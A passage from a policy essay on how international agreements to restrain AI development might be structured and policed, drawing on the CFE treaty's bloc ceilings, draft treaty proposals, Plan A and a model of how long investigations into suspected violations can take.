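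The governments in this dispute disagreed about what counted as a violation, which Oye thinks is one way reciprocity can fail. Better monitoring could not have settled the matter, because the Soviet data books showed where the weapons were. A government could create a similar dispute under an AI agreement by moving chips to a military or intelligence agency and claiming that the agreement covered only civilian data centres.

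The United States, Germany, Canada and Britain took the matter to the Joint Consultative Group, which met almost continuously that winter. In December the American negotiator, James Woolsey, told the Soviet defense minister in Moscow that Washington would accept the Soviet position only "over my dead body". In February the Soviet Union submitted corrected figures that still omitted the disputed units, and the American government announced that it would not send the treaty to the Senate.

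Gorbachev sent the chief of his general staff to Washington with new proposals in late May, and the 22 states approved a settlement in Vienna on 14 June 1991. The naval infantry and coastal defence units could keep their weapons, but the Soviet Union had to get rid of an equal number elsewhere (933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 pieces of artillery) and to limit the armoured vehicles of its missile forces. Neither side had to give up its interpretation of the treaty. Separately, the Soviet Union pledged to destroy or convert 14,500 weapons east of the Urals and to leave enough visible evidence for satellites to confirm it. Russia missed the 1995 deadline, and the other states accepted a new one in 2000.

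The dispute lasted nearly seven months, which is more than half of even the longest response window in Gan's example. The states could wait that long because they had a mild response available, which was to delay ratification without building more tanks, and because a few thousand Soviet weapons would not have given Moscow a decisive lead in the meantime.

Although the treaty recognised no leaders, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the settlement between themselves. They sometimes left their allies uninformed, and Germany, Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia complained, according to Harahan and Kuhn. This is some evidence that two governments can resolve an ambiguous case more easily than 22. But the two had been talking since December without success, so the change in the Soviet position probably mattered more than the number of governments negotiating. The Soviet Union was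 also both the suspect and the leader of the eastern bloc, and its allies could vote against it but could not discipline it.

### Eight states in place of one

The Warsaw Pact was already breaking up when its members signed the treaty. Hungary's parliament had voted 232 to 0 in June 1990 to start negotiations on leaving. The alliance dissolved in 1991, but the treaty's groups remained because the text defined them by listing their members. The Soviet Union dissolved at the end of that year, and eight of the new states had Soviet forces on their territory that the treaty covered. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had already chosen to stay out because they regarded the Soviet troops on their soil as occupiers and did not want to make the troops' presence look legitimate.

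Russia offered to act as something like a bloc leader. At a meeting in Brussels in January 1992, its representative said that only Russia needed to ratify the treaty and that it would settle any adjustments with the other former Soviet states. The same month, its treaty negotiator said Russia would coordinate inspections and weapons cuts for the new states. Harahan and Kuhn recount that the other governments in Brussels rejected the first proposal, and that Ukraine and other new states rejected the second. NATO governments wanted each new state to accept its own obligations, and the new states did not want Moscow to speak for them.

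Eight former Soviet republics then had to divide the Soviet Union's weapons allowance under the treaty. After months of talks among military experts, their leaders agreed on the shares in Tashkent on 15 May 1992. Of 13,150 tanks, Russia could keep 6,400, Ukraine 4,080 and Belarus 1,800. Armenia and Azerbaijan, which were at war with each other and both wanted more, got 220 each, as did Georgia. Moldova got 210 and Kazakhstan none in the treaty area. All 29 states accepted the result in Oslo three weeks later, and the treaty provisionally took effect in July.

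The division was hard to carry out. In the Caucasus, wars and collapsing governments left some of the new states unable to account for the weapons they had inherited. Because no leader was responsible for the group, the other treaty members had to deal with each government separately.

The limits on the flanks caused a longer dispute. The Soviet Union had agreed to them when its territory stretched well beyond both regions, but Russia inherited only part of that territory and wanted more forces in the south. It began asking for changes in 1993, and in November 1995 it failed to meet the limits on time. According to *When the Past Meets the Future* (Zellner and Dunay, 1998), a conference in May 1996 raised Russia's allowance in the original flank area from 4,360 weapons to 8,716, falling to 7,900 in 1999. Georgia, Ukraine, Azerbaijan and Moldova feared that the deal would legitimise Russian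 forces on their territory. They resisted growing pressure to ratify it and gave in only in May 1997, just before the deadline.

### Members of one bloc in the other bloc's alliance

Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, but under the treaty they still belonged to the eastern group. A negotiator had already told Zellner and Dunay that such an arrangement would be a kind of political science fiction.

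The tank limits show why Russia objected. The Soviet Union was allowed 13,150 tanks, which left at most 6,850 for the other five members of its group. By 2004 all of these countries, including both successors of Czechoslovakia, had joined NATO. NATO members could therefore legally have up to 26,850 tanks in the treaty area, while Russia could have 6,400. The Baltic states, which joined the same year, had no treaty limits. NATO countries kept fewer tanks than they were allowed, but Russia had agreed to equal ceilings, and the ceilings for Russia and NATO were no longer equal.

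The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says NATO's enlargement could not have broken the limits, because they applied to the treaty's western group, not to NATO itself. This is legally correct, but it does not answer the military complaint, since Poland would not have fought on Russia's side even though its tanks counted in the eastern group.

Russia wanted the treaty to recognise NATO as the only remaining group and to put a single ceiling on the whole alliance. Existing members would then have had to give up part of their allowance to new ones in each round of enlargement, and Zellner and Dunay thought this would probably have stopped enlargement after the first round. NATO proposed national limits instead. This reversed the positions of the 1970s, when Moscow's alliance wanted national limits and NATO wanted a single limit for each bloc. In both periods, each side favoured the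 limits that would restrict the other more.

NATO's approach largely prevailed. In November 1999 the treaty's members signed an adapted version that replaced the group ceilings with limits on each state's own forces and on all forces in its territory, including foreign ones. Only Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine ratified it. NATO members refused to ratify until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised. Russian officials denied that the withdrawals and ratification were formally linked. According to the Hudson Institute, President Putin complained in April 2007 that the treaty now did nothing except restrict where Russia could put forces on its own soil. Russia suspended its participation that December and withdrew in November 2023. NATO's members responded by suspending their own participation, most in 2023 and the rest in 2024.

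### Why the treaty outlived one of its blocs

The treaty may have survived because every state had signed for itself. If the Warsaw Pact had signed as an organisation, one of the two parties would have disappeared in 1991. Instead, its former members kept their obligations, and the Soviet Union's successors could take on shares of its obligations. Most of the cuts came after the Pact had dissolved. By the time Zellner and Dunay wrote, the treaty's members had eliminated 58,000 weapons and carried out about 3,000 inspections. The eastern group had become what Zellner and Dunay call a "fictitious unity", but this did not prevent the cuts and inspections, because its members had no need to act together once they had divided up the ceiling.

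On a less favourable reading, the bloc ceilings led to the later dispute because they assumed that countries would stay on the side where they had started. The drafters foresaw that a state might leave its group or join the other, but they provided only for an emergency conference of up to three weeks and did not decide what would happen to the state's share of the ceiling. When the eastern countries joined NATO, the whole system of limits had to change, and every state in the treaty had to ratify the new one. NATO could then insist that Russia first withdraw from Georgia and Moldova, and Russia had a grievance when ratification stalled.

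The first reading has stronger evidence. The treaty worked for about fifteen years after the Warsaw Pact ended, and Russia's attempt to sign for its neighbours failed because nobody else wanted it. The second reading explains why the treaty needed changing but not why the change failed. The 1999 version had already removed the bloc ceilings, and Russia had ratified it. The immediate obstacle was that Russian troops were in two countries that did not want them, and national limits would not have prevented that dispute. Russia would probably have objected to NATO's enlargement under any kind of treaty.

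An AI agreement with bloc ceilings would still need a rule for members that change sides. If each bloc may have 100 units of computing power and a country with 10 takes its share to the other bloc, the ceilings become 110 and 90, which leaves its old bloc 20 units behind. If both ceilings stay at 100, the new bloc must cut its other members' shares by a total of 10 units to make room, which is what Russia wanted NATO to do. Each rule favours one side, so the blocs would find it easier to choose a rule before they knew which of them would lose a member.

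## Proposals for an AI agreement led by the United States and China

The Cold War treaties made each state responsible for its own compliance, although the superpowers played a large part in drafting and policing them. Current proposals for AI would give the United States and China more formal power over other countries than those treaties did, but none would make either country responsible for its allies' compliance.

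### A council of two

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote in November 2025, includes the full text of a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. Any state could join, but the Executive Council running the agreement would at first have only two members, the United States and China. The council would decide by consensus, so each of them would have a veto. It could add members or invite other governments to its discussions without giving them a vote.

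Other members could recommend amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them. An amendment would take effect for all members as soon as the council agreed on it. Changes would therefore be much quicker than under the CFE treaty, whose 1999 revision never took effect. In an emergency, a technical body under the council could change the training limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both powers approved it.

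The limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need no permission. Some companies were already exceeding the upper limit in 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek had a model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. A French laboratory training a model in the middle range would need both American and Chinese approval, so each power would supervise the other's allies as well as its own.

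Members would have 120 days to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and place it under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. National authorities would look for clusters through compulsory registration, sales records and interviews with technicians. Intelligence agencies would check whether other governments had overlooked or hidden any clusters.

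The table compares the time a cluster needs to reach the upper training limit with the time Scher and colleagues expect registering all clusters of that size to take.

| Cluster size (H100s or equivalent) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Expected date of full registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
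| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Registering the smaller clusters takes about as long as a forbidden training run, so a violator that started on the first day might well finish one run before anyone found the chips. This would clearly breach the agreement but would hardly be decisive, because 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. The danger would come from a larger run, or from many runs that helped the violator learn to train better models.

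The United States and China would each assess compliance independently, and the technical body would have to give them everything it learned. No other member would have this right. If inspectors found something in an American ally's data centre, the technical body would have to tell China, so the United States could not keep the finding to itself.

### Who would judge an American ally

If China suspected an American ally of cheating, it would first complain to the ally, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, China could ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection. Once the council agreed, the ally would have to open the site within 24 hours. China and the ally would both have to approve the inspectors, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

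The weak point is that the council decides by consensus. The United States could refuse to send inspectors to an ally's data centre, or allow the inspection and then block a finding that the ally had broken the agreement. China could do the same for its partners, and neither would need to act in secret. The CFE treaty let any accused state block a finding against itself, whereas here only the two powers could block findings, but they could do so for any state they chose. A rule that an inspection goes ahead unless both powers object would solve much of this problem, but the two governments might reject it because it would also open their own sites to inspection.

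If the council deadlocked, China could resort to "protective actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres. The draft lets any member take them if it has credible evidence of a dangerous project, but only as a last resort, normally after sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Other members promise not to retaliate against a measured action, and the Executive Council reviews it afterwards. Scher and colleagues write these powers into the treaty because they think an explicit threat deters better and written conditions may prevent abuse.

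That reasoning is strongest for an isolated state that defies everyone else. An American ally probably has a defence treaty with the United States, yet under the draft, the United States would be expected to stand by while China attacked the ally's territory. American leaders might not do so, especially if they had just vetoed an inspection because they believed the ally. A dispute over a single building could then bring the two powers into conflict, which policing by blocs is meant to prevent.

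The draft gives the United States a large role in monitoring its allies and judging their conduct, but does not make it liable for them. The United States would face no penalty if it failed to notice an ally's secret project or voted against inspecting it.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a long scenario called Plan A. The group's *AI 2040*, which announced the scenario, describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and resume in 2040.

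In the essay *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how the two governments would control AI chips. They would jointly decide who could buy new ones, trace existing ones through customer records, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides could audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a government using the rest for a secret military project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

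That second estimate is important for false alarms because, if an agreement can tolerate some hidden chips, neither side has to treat each unexplained chip as an emergency. This only helps if both governments believe the estimate and think the chips they have found are not part of something larger.

Under Plan A, other countries would follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to advanced AI and a share of the wealth it creates. Alexander calls these countries "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and thinks their participation is desirable but not strictly necessary, since no other country could do much with AI. He describes the chip companies and factories outside the two powers as being in "client states kept on very short leashes". Dutch resistance to the MATCH Act suggests that such states have more independence than this, although the Netherlands makes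 chipmaking machines rather than chips.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* similarly argues that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, the European Union and the countries that host data centres would all bargain over access, exemptions and security guarantees, whereas *AI 2040* says worldwide participation would be "surprisingly easy". Friedman also reports that its individual authors give Plan A a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. If it did happen, they estimate about a 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years.

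Other objections concern enforcement. Plan A would put some Chinese data centres in Canada and some American ones in Mongolia, so that each power could destroy the other's computing capacity if the agreement failed. Friedman warns that this could encourage a government to strike first during a false alarm. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* compares the arrangement unfavourably with nuclear deterrence, because radar can detect a missile launch, while the evidence of a dangerous AI project might be a judgement by experts who often disagree.

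Another objection in the same critique is that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes between governments. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after release. Chinese regulators find the work acceptable, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. A scenario co-author replied that the team had considered how much structure to impose and would welcome a better idea. He thought research transparency and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation even if governments had to handle disputes case by case.

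Such agreements might well be better than none. But without a procedure for resolving disputes, neither government can predict how long one will last or what the other government will do in the meantime, and this uncertainty is most harmful when the evidence is ambiguous.

Joint control would also leave the two powers to police themselves. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that the American and Chinese governments could probably build larger covert projects than anyone else. In the earlier example of twenty states, the rate of false breakdowns could not fall below a certain level because the leaders could not clear themselves of suspicion. Plan A's mutual audits would lower that level more than any policing of allies could.

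### An allied partnership first

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* discusses an American-led partnership that would instead start with one side's allies building frontier AI together and offering China verifiable commitments as reassurance.

The partnership has one clear advantage for a bloc, which is that the United States would know a good deal about its allies' most advanced projects because it would be helping to run them. But China would see a group of states pooling their resources to stay ahead, and would have little reason to believe American reports about any one member. The commitments would therefore have to limit the partnership's own work and let Chinese inspectors check it. A promise that no ally was running a separate secret project would do little to reassure China if it feared the partnership's official project.

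Such commitments would also be hard to add later. By then the partnership's companies would have invested money and staff in continuing, and each ally would have to agree to let a rival look inside a joint laboratory.

### How long an investigation can take

Gan's model can be used to estimate how delay would affect an agreement. In its scenario, two countries pause together when one is six months behind the other in AI. The country behind would need 12 months to catch up in secret rather than six, because about 81 percent of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the country ahead. As it closes the gap, it has less to copy and must rely more on its own slower research. This catch-up time is the response window, which shrinks during the pause as computing capacity doubles every six months.

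The model then asks how short the window can get before the agreement stops being worth its cost. Let *m* be the number of findings per month that monitoring would produce about a secret programme, and *w* the window in months. The chance of catching the cheat in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). An uncaught cheat gains 2.2 compared with an open race, while a country that complies gains 1.5, so monitoring deters cheating if

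*m* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/*w* = 0.383/*w*.

Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the pause, so *m* can be at most 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if *w* is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. In the example, the window reaches this value at month 18.9, the last workable date for the agreement.

At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting this to 10 percent at the start of the pause would require monitoring that costs each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from pausing.

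Gan chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism and does not present month 18.9 as a forecast. The result also depends on what counts as a decisive advance. In the model, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused country, but the paused country restarts as planned and still reaches the most advanced level first. The window therefore matters only if a temporary lead has value in itself, for example if a government could use it militarily.

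The model has no blocs, so their effect has to be inferred from it. Gan does consider a delay between a finding and the response, and each month of delay shortens the window by a month. A one-month delay moves the last workable date from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9. If China had to wait while the United States investigated an ally, each month of the investigation would also shorten the window by a month.

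The last column of the table subtracts the critical 6.89 months from Gan's windows. It shows the longest routine investigation the agreement could withstand at each stage if restarting took no time.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Longest affordable investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 5.1 months |
| 6 | 10.3 | 3.4 months |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.7 months |
| 18 | 7.1 | 6 days |
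| 24 | 5.7 | None |

A leader could make up for the delay if its better access to its allies made monitoring cheaper, because the critical window is proportional to the cost of monitoring. For the agreement to stay workable until month 18.9, monitoring would have to become about 15 percent cheaper for each month the leader spent investigating. If a leader took two months to investigate but halved the cost, the agreement would last until month 25.4, longer than without the leader. If China investigated the ally itself, it would also need time, and with less access it might need more than the Americans would.

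These windows apply to a follower that cheats against the leading country. An American ally would be on the leading country's side, for which Gan assumes a fixed window of 12 months. In a variant where that window also shrinks as computing capacity grows, it falls to 7.0 months after a year, which leaves about four days for an investigation. An ally working alone with few chips would need much longer to gain a decisive lead, but one with access to the best American models might not.

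The model also exposes a difficulty in each of the other two proposals. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* includes in Plan A the principle that companies in several countries should be able to reach comparable levels of capability. This would spread power more widely but shorten the window in Gan's model. A follower with as much computing power as the country ahead catches up from six months behind in 4.4 months, so the agreement could not start at the baseline cost of monitoring. Plan A's pause is also meant to last five years, more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's main example. For such a pause to work in the model, Plan A's publication of research and audits of chips would have to make monitoring far cheaper or more effective than Gan assumes.

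An allied partnership could have the reverse problem. If it raised the share of control the United States could expect to win in a race from 50 to 55 percent, China would gain less from cooperating, and the last workable date would fall to month 10.8.

### An unexplained cluster in an allied country

Suppose that, a year into a pause, Chinese intelligence obtains sales records showing that a company in an American ally bought 1,000 chips as powerful as the H100. The ally has not declared them. If running, they would draw about 0.7 megawatts, too little for satellites to detect reliably, but they are broken and stored in a warehouse. Under the draft treaty, broken chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, so the company has violated the reporting rules without training anything.

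The table compares how each design would handle the case. The last row shows the full bloc arrangement, in which the leader is liable for its ally.

| Design | Who would probably notice | Who would investigate | Who must be convinced | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-power council | Either power's intelligence agencies | The ally, then inspectors if both powers agree | Both powers | Five days for the ally to explain, no deadline for the council |
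| Plan A | Both powers while tracing chips | Auditors from both powers | Both powers, by bargaining | No fixed date |
| Allied partnership | The United States | The United States and the ally | Nobody outside, unless China has been promised access | No fixed date |
| Bloc with a liable leader | Either leader | The ally's leader | The rival | About seven weeks in Gan's example |

The council would settle the matter fastest if Washington cooperated. The ally would explain within five days, inspectors could enter a day after the council agreed, and anyone who opened the crates would see that the chips did not work. If Washington objected to the inspection, perhaps because the warehouse also held military equipment, the procedure would stop, and China would have to drop the complaint or act alone.

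Plan A already predicts that far more than 1,000 chips will escape discovery, so the two governments could take their time. This makes it the most forgiving design in a case of this size. It would help less with 100,000 undeclared chips, which could pose a serious threat, because the two presidents would have to improvise a solution.

In an allied partnership, American officials might know within a day that the chips were broken. China would have no way to confirm it, and the Americans might be reluctant to give Chinese engineers access to a partner's equipment.

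A leader that was liable for its allies would have a reason to act quickly. American officials would visit the warehouse, invite Chinese engineers to count the chips and watch their destruction, and penalise the company for failing to report them. If the United States refused, it would be in breach. This is the main difference from the council, where a refusal is a lawful vote. The draft treaty could include the same obligation if each council member accepted liability for a list of allies and gave up its veto over inspections in their territory. It is uncertain whether Washington would sign such a clause, since it would be promising China access to other countries' property.

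If the chips were working, they could pass the 10²⁴ limit in 12 days, before any of these procedures was likely to finish. Because the parties to an agreement cannot depend on stopping the first forbidden run, they have to find the cluster before its owner can add enough chips, or repeat the work often enough, to gain a real advantage.

### The case for including every state

Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must eventually cover all countries. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing limits elsewhere, the next country would probably overtake them in a couple of years, though nobody knows how long it would then take to reach superintelligence.

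The evidence on how soon another country could catch up is mixed. According to *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), a group of states outside the two powers could probably pool enough computing capacity to build frontier models within a few years, although keeping up would take much more investment. It also reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in such countries. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) gives more reason for doubt, citing an estimate that the European Union's planned AI data centres and France's more ambitious projects would together provide perhaps 2 percent of the world's computing power in 2027, while the United States had about three quarters of AI supercomputer performance in 2025.

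Chatham House is probably closer to right about an ordinary race, in which other countries would have to keep pace with American spending. During a pause, they would only have to reach a fixed frontier, and better training methods would help them do so. Scher and colleagues report that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. After three more years at that rate, 16 chips could do in about four weeks what now takes them two years. The draft treaty would restrict AI research partly for this reason. If the restrictions failed, a small country or a company could become as important to the agreement as a major ally is today.

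Leaving a country out does not reduce the number of false alarms either. Washington and Beijing would still worry about an unexplained data centre in a non-member state, but they would lack the right to enter it and the agreed way to question its government that membership would give them.

The draft treaty would put considerable pressure on countries to join. Members could buy AI chips and run existing models under supervision. Non-members would normally be unable to buy chips or the machines to make them, and might face sanctions or protective actions. A member could leave with 12 months' notice but would have to surrender or permanently disable its large clusters. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to join once they understand the risks.

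That may be optimistic, because most members would have no vote on rules that the two powers could change at any time. The nuclear precedent suggests that many states will accept an unequal treaty, but that the few that refuse are often the ones that matter most. A larger council would give important states a better reason to join, but under the draft's consensus rule, each new council member could also veto inspections, including inspections of friendly states.

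An agreement could have both universal membership and leaders, since every state could sign for itself while the United States and China put extra pressure on their allies. But many states belong to neither side and have no leader to explain the alarms they set off, so the agreement would need international inspectors who could visit them. Those inspectors could also visit allies, so a leader would be useful mainly for getting them into an ally's building quickly and for punishing the ally if they found a violation.

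## Which states Washington and Beijing could answer for today

The United States leads a coalition with most of the world's capacity for advanced AI, but its members joined to build AI faster and have not agreed to let Washington supervise them. China has many partners, but few could train an advanced model. The blocs a restraint agreement would need therefore only partly exist, the American one much more than the Chinese one.

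### The countries that matter and what they hold

Besides the United States and China, an agreement would depend on countries that make chips or chipmaking machines, host large data centres, or have companies that train advanced models.

| What the country has | Main examples | Ties to Washington | Ties to Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | Netherlands, Japan | Defence treaties | China is a large customer |
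| Advanced chips | Taiwan, South Korea | Treaty with South Korea, arms sales to Taiwan | Heavy trade, and Beijing claims Taiwan |
| Large data centres | United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia | Reliance on American chips, no defence treaty | Trade and Chinese technology companies |
| Model developers | France, Canada, Britain | Defence treaties | Few in AI |

A bloc leader's task would depend on the state. To answer for the Netherlands, it would mostly have to vouch for Dutch exports, which officials can count. For the Emirates, it would need to know what is running inside data centres, where a permitted workload can look like a forbidden one.

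According to Chatham House's figures, all the countries outside the United States, including China, together have about a quarter of the world's AI supercomputer performance. Most allies could do little forbidden training at home, but several could help someone else do it by selling machines or chips.

### A coalition for building faster

The main American grouping is Pax Silica, which aims to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips. According to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF, seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, including the EU, for which the European Commission signed in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

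Thirty-five countries have also signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement, which commits them to policies that favour growth over strict regulation (MLex, *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*, 2026). Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who runs the initiative, wants people to appreciate that there is "no ceiling to technology" (IANS, *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations*, 2026). To lead this group into a restraint agreement, Washington would have to ask for nearly the opposite of what it asked for in June.

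On 15 November, a smaller group went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, which describes the technologies and infrastructure they want to protect. The signatories are the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that the declaration proposes five working groups and calls for stronger enforcement of each country's own policies. The signatories also affirm that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all".

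That vigilance is aimed at outsiders who might steal technology or gain control of a port or power grid. No member promises to let the others examine its own AI projects. The declaration also has no common list of controlled goods or binding export rules, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). The article also cites a Financial Times report that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign within days, although some EU members feared that the rules were too broad and could limit Europe's freedom to regulate. On 25 November, the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily still counted nine American partners in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026).

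Pax Silica could still help a restraint agreement somewhat, because its officials will know one another and a shared description of sensitive technology is a start on deciding what to count. But its members would have to negotiate their duties as a bloc from scratch, and Dutch opposition to the MATCH Act suggests they might resist a demand that Washington had not cleared with them first.

### What Washington could withhold

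Chips give Washington its strongest leverage, particularly in the Gulf. In 2023 and 2024, G42, the leading AI company in the Emirates, sold its holdings in Chinese companies and began replacing Chinese equipment to keep access to American technology. In May 2025 the Emirates promised Washington that it would do more to prevent the diversion of American technology, as part of a deal that included a very large data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The deal is closer to what a bloc leader needs than anything in the Pax Silica declarations, because a government accepted conditions on its own data centres in return for something it wanted.

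Washington's threat to stop chip deliveries would be weaker during a pause, because a data centre can run the chips it already has for years. Losing deliveries would mainly limit its growth. If the agreement also barred members from adding chips, Washington would have even less to withhold.

Of the nine countries that signed with the United States in San Francisco, only Australia, Britain, Japan and South Korea have a mutual defence treaty with it. Access to the American market matters to all nine, but tariffs also hurt American importers. A government that has already faced tariffs for other reasons may not connect new ones with its data centres.

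Washington can also act through its own companies. In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to disable access to two of its models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Such pressure doesn't need allied governments' consent, but it works only on countries that rely on American models, and it gives them a good reason to want their own.

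### Beijing's partners

China's nearest equivalent to Pax Silica is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). The organisation is meant to promote cooperation and global governance, and to keep AI development beneficial, safe and equitable. China Daily mentions no inspections, reporting duties or penalties for members that ignore the rules. The 28 countries that formed AI partnerships with China that week are mainly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

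There seems to be no public case of Beijing telling another country to stop an AI project, but it has had little reason to, since few of its partners have projects that would worry anyone. Its only formal defence ally is North Korea. Russia is a more capable partner, but it is a nuclear power that guards its independence and is very unlikely to let Chinese officials report on its laboratories to Washington.

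Beijing would also have less to withhold. China makes too few AI chips to offer many to partners in return for obedience. Its companies do supply models, but often by publishing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a partner that has downloaded these can keep using them whatever Beijing later decides.

China could become a more useful bloc leader if its chip exports grew, but for now it officially rejects grouping states into blocs. 凤凰网 reports that its foreign ministry responded to the San Francisco Declaration by calling AI the common wealth of humanity and objecting to closed, exclusive circles. To let Washington answer for Japan or the Netherlands, Beijing would have to recognise an American role that it criticises in public.

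### Many allies on one side, few on the other

In the earlier example, twenty states each had a 2 percent chance per year of setting off a false alarm. Suppose sixteen of them belong to an American bloc and two to a Chinese bloc, counting the leaders, and two belong to neither. The American bloc would then have a 28 percent chance of at least one false alarm each year, and the Chinese bloc 4 percent. Washington would have to explain a false alarm about once every three years, and Beijing about once every 25.

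This is a problem for an agreement that relies on reciprocity. A government has reason to accept its rival's explanations if it expects to need the same patience soon. China would seldom need that patience for an ally, but it might need it for its own data centres, which are probably far more numerous than those of any American ally and would set off more alarms than the example assumes. The likely exchange is therefore American patience about sites in China for Chinese patience about sites in countries allied with the United States. Both governments might accept that, but it differs from an agreement in which each vouches for its own bloc.

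The imbalance affects the leaders' incentives more than the number of breakdowns, because that number is the same whichever leader clears an alarm. States with no leader do affect the number of breakdowns. The table again assumes that leaders clear 80 percent of false alarms about their allies and none about themselves.

| States with no leader, out of 20 | Chance per year of an unexplained false alarm |
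|---|---|
| 0 | 10.6% |
| 2 | 13.5% |
| 5 | 17.6% |
| 10 | 24.0% |

The agreement's chance is 33 percent without any leaders, so ten unaligned states remove more than half of what the leaders could add to it.

Equal bloc ceilings would be harder to agree on than they were for tanks. If the United States has three quarters of the world's computing power, China has at most a quarter. To come down to China's level, the United States would have to give up at least two thirds of its computing power, and more if its allies received a share of the ceiling. China would have almost no allies to share its ceiling with. Ceilings in proportion to present holdings would avoid the cut but write the American lead into a treaty, which China would probably refuse.

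### States with two patrons or none

Taiwan is the hardest country to assign to either bloc, and no country matters more to the supply of chips. An agreement that tracks chips from the factory onwards has to begin largely there. Washington has closer ties to Taiwan than Beijing does, but Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China. If Beijing let Washington answer for Taiwan, it would concede that the United States had some authority over Chinese territory. Taiwan's government would not let Beijing answer for it.

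Taiwan is not a member of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the agency has inspected its nuclear sites for decades under arrangements that involve the United States. An AI agreement could similarly send international inspectors to Taiwanese chip factories without deciding which bloc the factories belong to.

The Gulf states and India have chosen to work with both powers. The Emirates and India signed the San Francisco Declaration and also belong with China to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. India has long refused alliances and criticised the Non-Proliferation Treaty as unequal, so it would be unlikely to follow Washington in an American bloc. The Emirates depend more on American chips, but they have money and could talk to another supplier if Washington pressed too hard.

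Having two patrons could help if both wanted the same thing. Washington and Beijing could each press the Emirates to open a suspicious data centre to inspectors, and neither would be vouching for a close ally. But each might instead excuse the state to keep it from moving closer to the other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with India's nuclear programme when it suited them.

### When a Chinese company rents chips abroad

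A Chinese company can rent chips that it could not import. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in November that Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced American chip that China can buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A data centre in a third country may have better chips and can offer them to customers over the internet.

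Suppose a Chinese company rents American-designed chips from a Singaporean operator whose building is in Malaysia, and the building's power use looks like training. If asked about it, Washington could truthfully reply that the customer is Chinese and Malaysia is not an American ally, and Beijing that the building is abroad and full of American chips. We still wouldn't know from either reply what the chips were doing.

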